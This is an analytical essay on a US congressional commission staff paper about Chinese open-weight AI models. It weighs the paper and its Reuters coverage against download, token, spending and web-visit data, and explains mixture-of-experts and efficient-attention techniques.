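# The US Commission Paper on Chinese Open-Source AI Models: Its Claims and the Evidence

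## What the commission's paper said and how it was reported

On 23 March 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body of the US Congress, published *Two Loops*, a staff paper on Chinese artificial intelligence by Ngor Luong, a senior policy analyst. Luong argued that Chinese developers lead the world in AI models that anyone can download. She also argued that the use of these models in Chinese industry produces data that improves later models, and that US limits on chip exports have little effect on this process.

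Reuters covered the paper the same day. In *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*, Laurie Chen wrote that models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and other Chinese firms "now dominate worldwide usage rankings". This claim is broader than Luong's and does not appear in her paper.

### The Commission and its standing

Congress created the Commission (USCC) on 30 October 2000, in the defence authorisation act for 2001. Under its founding statute, the Commission must monitor and investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. It may hold hearings, take testimony and request information from any federal agency, including the CIA. By 1 December each year, it must send Congress a report with recommendations for new laws or executive action.

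The statute does not oblige Congress or anyone else to act on the Commission's recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2021) includes an advisory role in its working definition of such commissions.

The commission has twelve members. According to USCC's *About Us* page, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each appoint three members for renewable two-year terms, and a nonpartisan professional staff supports them. USCC's *Commission Members* page lists Randall Schriver, a Republican appointee and former assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs, as chair for the 2026 cycle. The vice chair, Michael Kuiken, is a Democratic appointee who worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years. Other members include the historian Hal Brands; Leland Miller, whose firm China Beige Book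 surveys the Chinese economy; and former senior officials from the Trump White House and the Biden Commerce Department.

Kuiken, the only commissioner Chen quotes, also sits on an advisory council of Anthropic. Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models, and it competes with the Chinese developers in the paper. The connection is worth disclosing, but it is not evidence that the staff's analysis is wrong.

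A staff paper carries less authority than the Commission's annual report. Luong prepared hers at the Commission's request to support its deliberations. According to a disclaimer after the appendices, the paper's release "does not necessarily imply an endorsement by the Commission, any individual Commissioner" or other staff. Chen did not mention this and attributed Luong's sentences to the Commission.

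The paper also makes no formal recommendations to Congress, which belong in the Commission's annual report. It ends with nine "areas for additional consideration", several of them worded as "Congress could consider". One idea is to have NIST, the US standards agency, work on common standards and tests for AI before Chinese models become the default starting point for developers. Another is to ask for reciprocity or transparency from models on US-based platforms, since Chinese developers gain from worldwide contributions while Chinese law restricts the export of data.

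### Models, weights and chips

Most of these models are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A model's weights, often many billions of numbers, determine what it predicts for a given input.

Developers find good values for the weights by training. A computer has the model predict each next token in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Luong reports that Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba with about a trillion weights, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has them can run the model. The computer passes a user's request through the weights and calculates an answer one token at a time. Developers pay the large cost of training before they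 have any customers, while the cost of running the model grows with every request.

Both kinds of work consist mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games, do this far faster than ordinary processors, and developers of large models run thousands of them at once. Better chips do the arithmetic faster, and a developer without them has to train for longer, settle for a smaller model or find ways to use less computation. This is why Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though Chen reported that in December 2025 it approved exports of the second-most advanced chip made by Nvidia, the leading American supplier. In Luong's comparison of 2025 models, the largest American training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. The largest Chinese run, for Qwen3-Max,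 took about 1.5 × 10^25, or about 3% as many.

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and sells access to it, through a product such as ChatGPT or through an API, a paid connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Most of the leading American models are closed, partly because the weights embody expensive know-how that the companies treat as a trade secret. If a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it without sending data to the developer, and change it, within the terms of the licence.

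Developers usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. The starting model is called the base model, and the result is called a derivative. For example, ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, made a video captioning tool by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so it did not have to pay to repeat the general training. Developers can also make derivatives by merging models or compressing one to run on cheaper hardware. They publish most of this work on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and counts their downloads.

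The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* places models on a spectrum from closed through open-weight to fully open-source. Luong defines a fully open-source model as one released with its code, training data and weights, and an open-weight model as one released with its weights alone. In a box of definitions on the third page, she concedes that most of the models she calls "open" "are only open-weight". Yet her key findings on the first page describe an "open-source approach" in which most Chinese labs publish source code and weights, and Chen uses "open-source" throughout. That term is too loose because someone with the weights of a Chinese model can run and alter it, but cannot look through the training data to see what the developer included or left out, and cannot rebuild the model from scratch.

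### The argument in five steps

Luong's case runs as follows.

1. **Open release.** Most Chinese labs publish their weights, attach permissive licences and charge much less than American competitors for access through an API. Luong connects this to more than a decade of state support for open technology and to the shortage of advanced chips. She leaves open whether China chose the approach or had to adopt it.

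2. **The first loop.** Free and cheap models attract developers, who adapt them and publish the results. Chinese labs also build on one another's base models, so that one company's improvement becomes the starting point for its rivals. Better models then attract more developers. Luong calls this loop digital, because all of it happens in software.

3. **The second loop.** Factories, logistics firms and robot makers put the models to work. Their work generates data, such as camera images from a production line, that no one can collect from the internet. The data improve the next models, which can take on harder jobs and so generate richer data. This is the physical loop, and Luong thinks China is well placed to exploit it because of the size of its manufacturing sector.

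4. **Small models as the link.** A camera system that looks for defects in a Guangdong factory has no need of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. It needs a small one, which engineers have fine-tuned on pictures from that production line and can run on equipment at the site. The first loop supplies the base model, and the factory supplies the data.

5. **Export controls.** American controls restrict the chips that developers use to train frontier models. Fine-tuning a small model takes a fraction of that computing power. The controls therefore bear on the first loop and leave the second largely alone, so that even successful limits on training might not stop China from building an advantage in industrial AI.

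Luong supports these steps with different kinds of evidence. For the first loop, she cites counts of downloads and derivatives, some of which the Commission's staff gathered. For the second, she cites examples, Chinese policy documents and a forecast that useful public text will run short. She writes that industrial data "could become a critical source of AI advantage", but also lists obstacles within China, including data scattered across separate organisations and laws that restrict sharing personal data.

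The argument depends most on the fourth step. Luong supports it with a position paper by Nvidia researchers, who argue that small models can handle most of the routine work inside larger AI systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. The paper sets out a view of where the field is heading, and it concerns software agents more than factory equipment. If Chinese factories and robots turn out to need models close to the frontier, a shortage of advanced chips will hold back the second loop as well as the first, and much of the fifth step will no longer hold. Luong allows for this when she writes that US policy "could be targeting the wrong layer of the competition" if the models that matter most to industry are small, specialised and open. But in the key findings she writes, without any such condition, that open models and manufacturing "are mutually reinforcing".

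### The headline and the text

The description of China's "open-source dominance" in Chen's headline is close to the paper, in which Luong writes that "China dominates the global open ecosystem". She means the market for downloadable models and their derivatives. (The "dominance" in her full title refers to Chinese manufacturing.) The sentence about "worldwide usage rankings" goes further than the paper in two respects.

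Chen names Hugging Face and OpenRouter as the sources of these rankings. Hugging Face counts downloads, which do not show how much a model is used. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, publishes a measure of use, in tokens, but Luong does not rely on it. Her paper mentions OpenRouter only in endnote 132, which accompanies a passage on how hard it is to compare Chinese and American token counts. Chen presents the sentence about rankings as background and does not attribute it to the Commission, but it sits between two paragraphs that summarise the Commission's views, so a quick reader will take all three as findings of the paper. The statement may have accurately described the rankings in March 2026, but it needs evidence from a source other than *Two Loops*.

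Chen also omits two of Luong's points about the American lead. Luong writes that closed American models "remain slightly ahead of Chinese open counterparts by most measures", and she devotes a section to the American lead in applications, the products that people use. ChatGPT had about 5.7 billion web visits in December 2025, against some 450 million for DeepSeek, the leading Chinese chatbot in her table. Her one exception is AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, because the three most-visited firms in that category all have ties to China. Chen's headline refers to an American lead under threat, and she writes that US companies have invested billions to stay at the forefront. But on performance, she reports only that Chinese labs have narrowed the gap.

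Chinese firms can lead in the supply of downloadable models while American firms keep most of the visible end users, so both parts of Luong's account can be true. Web visits measure a chatbot's popularity but miss a Qwen model running inside another company's customer service system, a problem she discusses in an appendix. A sentence about Chinese dominance in worldwide usage can suggest that Chinese firms lead in both markets if it leaves out the American share of visible users.

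Smaller changes in the Reuters report also make the claims stronger. According to the summary lines at the top, China is "best positioned" to benefit from a move towards physical AI, but further down Chen writes that it "may be better positioned". Another summary line describes Chinese AI as "overtaking US models in data collection". Luong expects China to gain such an advantage, but she does not measure how much industrial data either country collects. Chen also refers to "some estimates" that about 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese models, but Luong cites a single rough estimate from a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

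The Reuters report opens by saying that Chinese open-source AI is creating a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", a phrase Chen puts in quotation marks and attributes to the Commission. The phrase does not appear in *Two Loops* or on the web page where the Commission presents the paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), which repeats the key findings. It is a fair summary of Luong's view, since she writes of loops that reinforce each other and of advantages that compound. Chen names no source other than the Commission. The phrase may come from Kuiken, whom she interviewed for the same report, or from a statement the Commission sent to journalists.

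*China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* (2026), a newspaper's 24 March reprint of the agency's report, kept the phrase in its first sentence. On the same day a trade-press article, *China's use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026), used it without quotation marks to describe the Commission's warning, although the phrase does not come from the paper itself.

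Kuiken spoke to Chen about embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles and other machines. He saw "a bit of a deployment gap" between the two countries, said that such a gap compounds over time, and added, "We're starting to see that compounding now." He also told her that the Commission was watching how China applies AI to biotechnology, quantum computing and advanced materials. In the paper, Luong treats a compounding industrial advantage mostly as something that could develop, whereas Kuiken described one already under way. His published remarks include no figures for it.

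### How Beijing regards the Commission

In 2025 China's foreign ministry responded to one of the Commission's reports by calling the Commission ideologically biased and not credible, and the report false information, according to *时隔多年访问中国后，美反华机构：以后我们每年都要去中国* (观察者网, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. The same article includes a warmer message from the Chinese embassy in Washington, which welcomed a visit by the Commission in July 2026 and hoped it would help the American side see China objectively.

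That visit, to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, was the Commission's first official trip to China since 2019. The delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and business representatives. In USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), Schriver said that the delegation went to test its analysis "against the ground truth" and welcomed disagreement from its hosts. But Khushboo Razdan reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (2026) that China's biggest technology companies would not meet the delegation. Kuiken said the lack of meetings was "itself a data point".

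In *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了*, 观察者网 (2026) reported an explanation from Denis Simon, an analyst who has long studied Chinese technology. Simon said the Chinese see the Commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. Its past reports have recommended closer scrutiny of Chinese technology policy, supply chains and AI, so a frank conversation with its members would carry risk for a company and little benefit. David Zhang of the research firm Trivium China said more bluntly that anything an executive told the Commission might appear in its annual report as grounds for the next round of restrictions.

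Simon's description fits the statute, which requires the Commission to recommend action as well as report facts. The facts in Luong's paper are fairly easy to check, because nearly everything in it comes from public material: Hugging Face pages, the model database of the research group Epoch AI, company announcements, news reports and Chinese government documents. This material is a better guide to the first loop than to the second, because anyone can count downloads and derivatives, while what a factory does with its data is known mostly to the factory and its suppliers. Luong's main example of the second loop, the camera system in Guangdong, comes from a press release by Huawei, which sells the network equipment for such systems.

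## What the usage counts show

Chinese models are ahead of American ones in downloads, in the number of published derivatives and, since early 2026, in tokens processed through OpenRouter. American products get far more web visits, and closed models, which most leading American companies sell, still take most of the money that OpenRouter's customers spend. Each count leaves out a large part of the market, so together they are better evidence of who is ahead than of the size of the lead.

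### Downloads

Luong takes her main download figure from the American Truly Open Models (ATOM) project, which found that Chinese models overtook American ones on Hugging Face in August 2025. The project campaigns for stronger American open models, so a large Chinese lead supports its argument, but it publishes its method and list of models, which anyone can check.

The project's fullest account, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), came out a few weeks after the Commission's paper. It tracks about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. A year later, American models had 723 million and Chinese models had 1.15 billion.

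China leads the United States in downloads because of Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026. All other Chinese developers combined had roughly 200 million, far fewer than US developers. Lambert and Brand write that MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, all known for large and capable models, are "far from dominating the adoption metrics". On Hugging Face, only Alibaba dominates, although Reuters also named Moonshot AI and MiniMax as firms whose models dominate usage rankings.

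Hugging Face defines a download loosely. A model on the site consists of multiple files, and developers often split the weights across many of them. To avoid counting one download many times, the site counts requests for a single file, by default a small one called config.json that describes the model's structure. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file adds one to the total, even if a program only requests details about the file without downloading it. The site also counts repeat requests from the same user, according to a note in its *Publisher Analytics*.

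Automated systems can therefore add a lot to the totals. Many software teams have a server rebuild and test their program after every change, and if the program includes a model, the server may request it each time. A team that makes fifty changes in a day can add fifty downloads without adding a user. Lambert and Brand think this especially inflates the figures for small models, which take little computing power to load in a test. About three-quarters of the downloads they track are of models with fewer than ten billion parameters (roughly, weights), and Qwen is very strong in that range. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of six other developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral.

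Other factors make the totals too low. A company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, and cloud providers may keep their own copies for customers. China restricts access to Hugging Face, and developers there can use ModelScope, a similar platform that Alibaba launched in 2022. The totals probably exclude much of the use inside China.

A count of distinct users would settle part of this. Hugging Face sells publishers a log that identifies each person or machine by a scrambled code, but the log covers only the publisher's own models, so outsiders cannot use it to compare Qwen's users with those of Meta's Llama. In a post on the site's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who records the public download totals daily also reported that some all-time totals had gone down.

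The growth since mid-2025 may also be somewhat overstated, because Lambert and Brand changed their method at about the time the lead changed hands. Up to 10 July 2025, they used Hugging Face figures and filtered out abnormal spikes. From August, they added their own daily readings without a filter. Some of the increase in the gap, from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026, may be noise that the earlier method would have removed.

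Chinese developers probably did overtake American developers in downloads, since a separate study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face also found this, though with a much narrower gap. In that study, Chinese developers had 17% of downloads over the past year and American developers 15.8%, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025). Together these shares make up only about a third of downloads, so most went to models from neither group. The Chinese share depends on which models are counted. It is 56% in the ATOM figures, which cover selected language models from well-known developers.

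### The Commission's top ten

The Commission's staff also made their own count. Luong reports that seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face between 8 November and 8 December 2025 were Chinese. The ranking probably covers only larger models. She doesn't state this limit in her text, but a note under her figure says that "large-scale means more than three billion parameters", which would have little purpose if the staff had included smaller models.

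A limit of this kind probably would not have created the Chinese majority. Lambert and Brand list the most downloaded models in each size class as of May 2026. Merging their lists gives an overall top ten with seven Chinese models, all versions of Qwen, and three American ones. Four of the ten have about two billion parameters or fewer.

Tarsier2-Recap-7b, the ByteDance model that writes captions for videos, ranked first in the Commission's list, but a download count is a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company captioning millions of clips would run the model on many machines at once, and each machine might request the files whenever it started. A few such companies could lift a specialised tool above models that far more people use. It is impossible to tell from the public figures whether this happened with Tarsier.

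Tarsier is not on Lambert and Brand's May 2026 list of the ten most downloaded models with seven to nine billion parameters, although the Qwen model that ByteDance built it from is tenth, with 30 million downloads. Perhaps they do not track Tarsier, or perhaps its weeks at the top were a short burst. Luong later cites its popularity as a sign that small, specialised models are in demand, but in either case it is weak evidence for that. Tarsier also has about seven billion parameters, which makes it "large-scale" under the note to her own figure.

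American developers do better among larger models. To compare models of different ages and sizes, Lambert and Brand score each model by dividing its downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super about 11 after 60 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. Some large Chinese models have also done well. GLM-5, from Z.ai, scored 7.4 after 90 days, and DeepSeek has 47% of downloads in the class above 250 billion parameters.

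### Derivatives

Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by the end of 2025, according to Luong. The American Action Forum counts more than 113,000, more than the derivatives of Meta's and Google's models combined. A derivative is usually better evidence of a developer's choice than a download, because someone had to pick a base model, change it and publish the result.

Making a derivative can still take little work. Luong's count includes copies that someone has only compressed, and a popular model soon has many of those. Hugging Face identifies each derivative's parent from a label, so missing or wrong labels distort the count.

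Lambert and Brand use a stricter count that excludes copies repackaged for use on personal computers and requires more than five downloads. Some spam still gets through, and they attribute most of a spike in June 2024 to it. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11%. The total Chinese share was 70%, so all other Chinese developers together accounted for about one percentage point.

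I would expect both counts to miss a good deal of commercial work.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records has little reason to publish the result and may have good reasons to keep it private.

### Releases

The United States has still released more open models than China. Luong uses a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, in which the cumulative number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number rose from 213 to 622. China's total grew more than tenfold and America's less than threefold, but China started from a very low base. American developers added more open models over the period, 409 compared with 305 from Chinese developers.

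The Chinese government gives a much higher figure. In July 2025 the State Council Information Office put the number of Chinese releases at 1,509 and said that China had overtaken the United States. Most of the gap between 337 and 1,509 probably comes from what each side counts as a model. Some trackers count every fine-tuned variant separately, as Luong explains in a footnote, and others count only original models that are publicly known. The Qwen3 family has 66 members by Lambert and Brand's count, so a tracker could count it as one model or as 66.

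There may also be a simpler reason. Luong describes the 1,509 as open releases, but the headline of the Xinhua article she cites refers to "Large Models Released" and does not mention openness. If the total includes closed models, it is not comparable to Epoch's count of open ones. In any case, a release shows only that a developer has published a model, which may never have been used.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

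Token counts track actual use more closely, because they rise only when someone runs a model. OpenRouter's customers are developers and companies that can switch models easily, so its figures change quickly after new releases and price cuts.

At the start of 2026, Chinese models dominated only the open-model part of this traffic. Lambert and Brand found that their share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% over the fourteen months to January, based on the ten most-used open models each month. But OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled only 31% of all tokens in the first week of December 2025. Together, these figures suggest that Chinese open models handled roughly a quarter of all traffic at the turn of the year.

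That changed within weeks. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported a Chinese share of 61% in late February. Usage of one model, MiniMax M2.5, had nearly tripled to 2.45 trillion tokens in a week. So the Reuters sentence about usage rankings was a fair description of OpenRouter on 23 March, but the Chinese lead was only about a month old.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models came first in the week to 22 November 2026, for the thirtieth week in a row. Customers used 210 trillion tokens that week. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, with 111 trillion tokens between them, and the other three were American, with 19 trillion.

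The Chinese share of all tokens was therefore at least 53%. It could be much higher, since about 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, and the article does not give those models' countries of origin. The American share was between 9% and 47%.

DeepSeek held the top two places that week, followed by Z.ai and Tencent. Alibaba, which accounts for most downloads of Chinese models, was not in the top four. China ranks first in both downloads and tokens, but different companies account for its lead in each.

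Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in July 2026 that Chinese models handled about 58% of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter. That share had tripled since mid-January and had overtaken the American models' share in March. In early 2025 it was below 10%.

However, a few users can produce a large token count. By November 2026, 79% of OpenRouter's tokens came from customers whose traffic looked like that of AI agents, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent calls a model many times to finish one task, and each time it typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for people. On those averages, one agent's task could use several hundred times as many tokens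 as one person's chat.

Free offers can distort the ranking too. The consultancy Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly volume to free access to Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers who try a model because it is free may stop using it once they have to pay.

OpenRouter also carries only a small part of the world's AI traffic. Yicai Global points out that its figures exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. The Chinese government reported domestic use of more than 30 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion in the first week of December, about a fortieth of that daily rate. Luong warns that the Chinese figures are not comparable with American token data, but even if they are several times too high, OpenRouter's volume is still much smaller.

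It is hard to say which country these omissions favour. The counts leave out companies that have settled on one American model and buy access directly from its developer. They also leave out companies that run Qwen on their own servers, and nearly everyone who uses a Chinese chatbot in China.

### Spending

OpenRouter's spending figures give a rough idea of who earns money from this traffic. In the week of 23 November 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens, but closed models took in nearly three-quarters of the spending. Customers therefore paid about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

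OpenAI and Nvidia publish open-weight models, and some Chinese models are closed, so the divide between open and closed models does not exactly match the one between Chinese and American models. But Yicai Global draws a similar conclusion when comparing models by nationality. It finds that non-Chinese models remain highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks, and that Chinese developers have trouble turning their traffic into revenue.

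Token growth is also a poor measure of business growth. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on the platform grew 52-fold, but spending grew only 8.4-fold because the average price per token fell by 84%. A developer's income could therefore rise much less than its token count in 2026.

### Web visits and users by country

Visits to chatbot websites show almost the opposite of token counts. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated that US models received 93% of the world's visits to language-model sites in August 2025. Luong's December 2025 figures, from AICPB, a Chinese firm that ranks AI products, show nearly thirteen times as many visits to ChatGPT as to DeepSeek.

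American products also led most other categories in AICPB's counts. GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, had 304 million visits, while Baidu's Comate had fewer than 2 million. The gap was smaller for video generators, where OpenAI's Sora had 35 million visits and Kuaishou's Kling had 14 million.

Luong discusses the weaknesses of these figures in an appendix. RAND's figures come from Similarweb, which estimates website visits from a sample of devices and misses use through apps. AICPB draws on several sources but does not fully explain its method or how it categorises products. American products are typically made for a world market, while most Chinese ones are made for users in China, who rely heavily on mobile apps. A count of web visits is therefore likely to favour American products.

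Web visit counts also exclude American and Chinese models that run inside other companies' products. For these reasons, Luong thinks it is too early to judge which country's models are more widely used in applications, and she lists better measurement among the matters for Congress to consider.

Microsoft instead measures how common AI use is in each country. It put the adoption rate in the second half of 2025 at 28.3% in the United States and 16.3% in China, though its data on China are thinner. China has about four times as many people, so even the lower rate would mean more than twice as many users.

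Microsoft's rates do not show whose models people use. An American who talks to a customer service system built on Qwen counts as a user in the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* makes this point about comparisons between countries in general, arguing that as more American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, part of America's apparent success in spreading AI is due to Chinese developers.

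### The claim about 80% of start-ups

The most quoted statistic on American use of Chinese models comes from a remark by Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) partner whose rough estimate Luong cites. Casado said of entrepreneurs who pitch to the firm, "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model" (The Economist, 21 August 2025).

This was an impression of the companies that one firm meets, and the article mentions no survey. Companies that seek money from a16z may well differ from other start-ups. It is also unclear whether "they" means all of these companies or only those that use open models.

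The firm has since made a narrower claim. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* states that 80% of developers "building with open source tools" use Chinese ones. This figure excludes developers who build only on closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

If a quarter of start-ups use open models and 80% of those use Chinese ones, then 20% of all start-ups use Chinese open models (0.25 × 0.80). If half of start-ups use open models, the share is 40%. It reaches 80% only if every start-up uses an open model.

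Most retellings drop this condition or state the claim more firmly. Luong applies the figure to all US start-ups and adds that they use Chinese base models to develop derivatives, which Casado did not say. VC Cafe describes the figure as a share of the pitches the firm receives. The American Action Forum still limits it to developers who use open-source tools, but presents it as the finding of a report.

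OpenRouter's data suggest that 80% was too high an estimate of the share of all start-ups using Chinese models in 2025. Chinese models handled 58% of US companies' tokens in July, about triple their share in mid-January, so they handled only about a fifth at the start of the year. These figures measure tokens rather than companies, and a start-up that sends most of its work to Claude may still use Qwen for a small task. The 80% claim has a weak origin, but the rise to 58% means that the use of Chinese models it describes has since become much more common.

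### The measures compared

The table gives the most recent figure above for each measure.

| Measure | Leader | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | China, 1.15 billion to 723 million (March 2026) | Includes repeat and automated requests |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face | China, with 70% (February 2026) | Misses private derivatives and depends on labels |
| Open models released | United States, 622 to 337 (2025) | No agreed rule for what counts as a separate model |
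| OpenRouter tokens | China, with at least 53% (November 2026) | One platform, on which agents use most of the tokens |
| OpenRouter spending | Closed models, with nearly three-quarters (2026) | Divides models by openness and not by country |
| Visits to chatbot websites | United States, with 93% (August 2025) | Misses apps and models inside other products |
| Share of people who use AI | United States, 28.3% to 16.3% (late 2025) | Does not show whose models people use |

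## How Chinese labs build strong models with fewer chips

Chinese labs save computation by using only a small part of a model for each token, storing less of the text it has processed, and rounding its numbers. After the main training run, they add more training that takes fairly little computation. American labs can do all of this too, so these methods do not fully explain how Chinese labs stay close with far less computing power. US companies and congressional investigators say that Chinese labs also copied skills from American models. Estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best public American ones, depending on the tasks and how the gap is measured.

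### Mixture-of-experts models

A language model is a stack of layers that each token passes through in order. In each layer, the model first gathers information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. It then transforms the result with a large block of weights. A mixture-of-experts model splits this block into many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

A small component called a router gives every expert a score for the token. The model runs the token through only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher-scoring experts. The router learns how to score experts during training. Developers have to spread tokens fairly evenly among the experts, because an expert that rarely gets a token learns little, and one that gets too many holds up the chips waiting for its output.

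DeepSeek's version has many small experts plus some shared ones that handle every token, so the others do not all have to learn the same basics. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 keeps this design with minor changes from V3, the 2024 model behind DeepSeek's breakthrough.

The table compares each model's total parameters with the number it uses per token. The figures for Qwen3, Kimi K2 and MiniMax come from Luong, those for R1 from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and those for the newest model from DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

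| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Total divided by used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 flagship (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| MiniMax M2 family | 230 billion | 10 billion | 23 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 748 billion | 16 billion when writing | 47 |

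The last total includes 196 billion parameters in Engram, a memory where the model looks up stored patterns. Without Engram, the ratio is about 35.

The number of parameters used per token largely determines the cost of training:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per active parameter for each prediction. Making the prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four.

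For example, suppose Alibaba trained the Qwen3 flagship on 36 trillion tokens, the number Luong gives for Qwen3-Max. The formula gives 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's database has the same estimate.

Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for each token would need 1.2 × 10^26, about 31 times as many.

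Moonshot's model would probably be better if it used all trillion parameters for every token instead of about a thirty-first of them. The design also saves little memory, since the chips must hold every expert in case the router picks it.

### The ratio of 33

Luong's computation figure for xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) is about 33 times the one for Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25). The similarity to the factor of 31 for Kimi K2 is a coincidence, because the Kimi factor compares a model with a hypothetical version of itself, while Luong's figures are for two real models from different companies.

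American labs use this design too, so it cannot explain the difference between the countries. Luong notes that it is now standard for leading models. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token.

The ratio of 33 also depends heavily on the choice of Grok 4. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max "speculative". Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, equally speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, only 4.4 times the figure for Qwen3-Max. On Epoch AI's general capability index, GPT-5 scored 150, Grok 4 about 147 and Qwen3-Max about 145. If the estimates are right, xAI used more than seven times as much computation as OpenAI to train a model that scored lower.

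OpenAI has also trained a good model with relatively little compute. Training its open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, almost the same as the Qwen3 flagship, and it scored about the same as the flagship's first version.

A company's total computing budget is a better guide to what it can attempt than the cost of its final training run. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Both Chinese companies spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A lab with a tenth of the budget can afford a decent final run, but it can test far fewer ideas first.

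### Attention that needs less memory

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers for each token: a key, which helps it find the token again, and a value, which holds the token's information. This key-value cache grows with the text. The number of comparisons grows faster, roughly quadrupling when the text doubles in length.

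Requests to models now often contain long texts, especially when they come from agents. Chinese labs have reduced the computing resources these requests need, mainly by shrinking the keys and values a model stores, reading fewer of them, or replacing most of them with a fixed-size store.

DeepSeek does the first two. *GLM-5 Scales Up* explains that DeepSeek's sparse attention processes only the most relevant parts of a long input. Z.ai used the same method in GLM-5. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that combines Compressed Sparse Attention with Heavily Compressed Attention. As their names suggest, both shrink the cache, and Compressed Sparse Attention also reads only selected parts of it.

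DeepSeek went further with V4.1-Flash. Several layers share one cache and reuse each other's choices of what to read. The model has one part for reading and another for writing. Most of a user's prompt doesn't go through the writing part's full computation, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. This suits agents, which typically read far more than they write.

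Moonshot used a method called Kimi Delta Attention to replace most of the cache in its Kimi models with a table that stays the same size however long the text gets. For each new token, the model looks up the value the table already holds for the token's key and writes in only the difference between that value and the new one. Old information gradually fades from the table.

A fixed-size table cannot hold every detail, so Moonshot keeps full attention in some layers. Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, uses the new method in 69 layers and full attention in 24, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). So only about a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the text.

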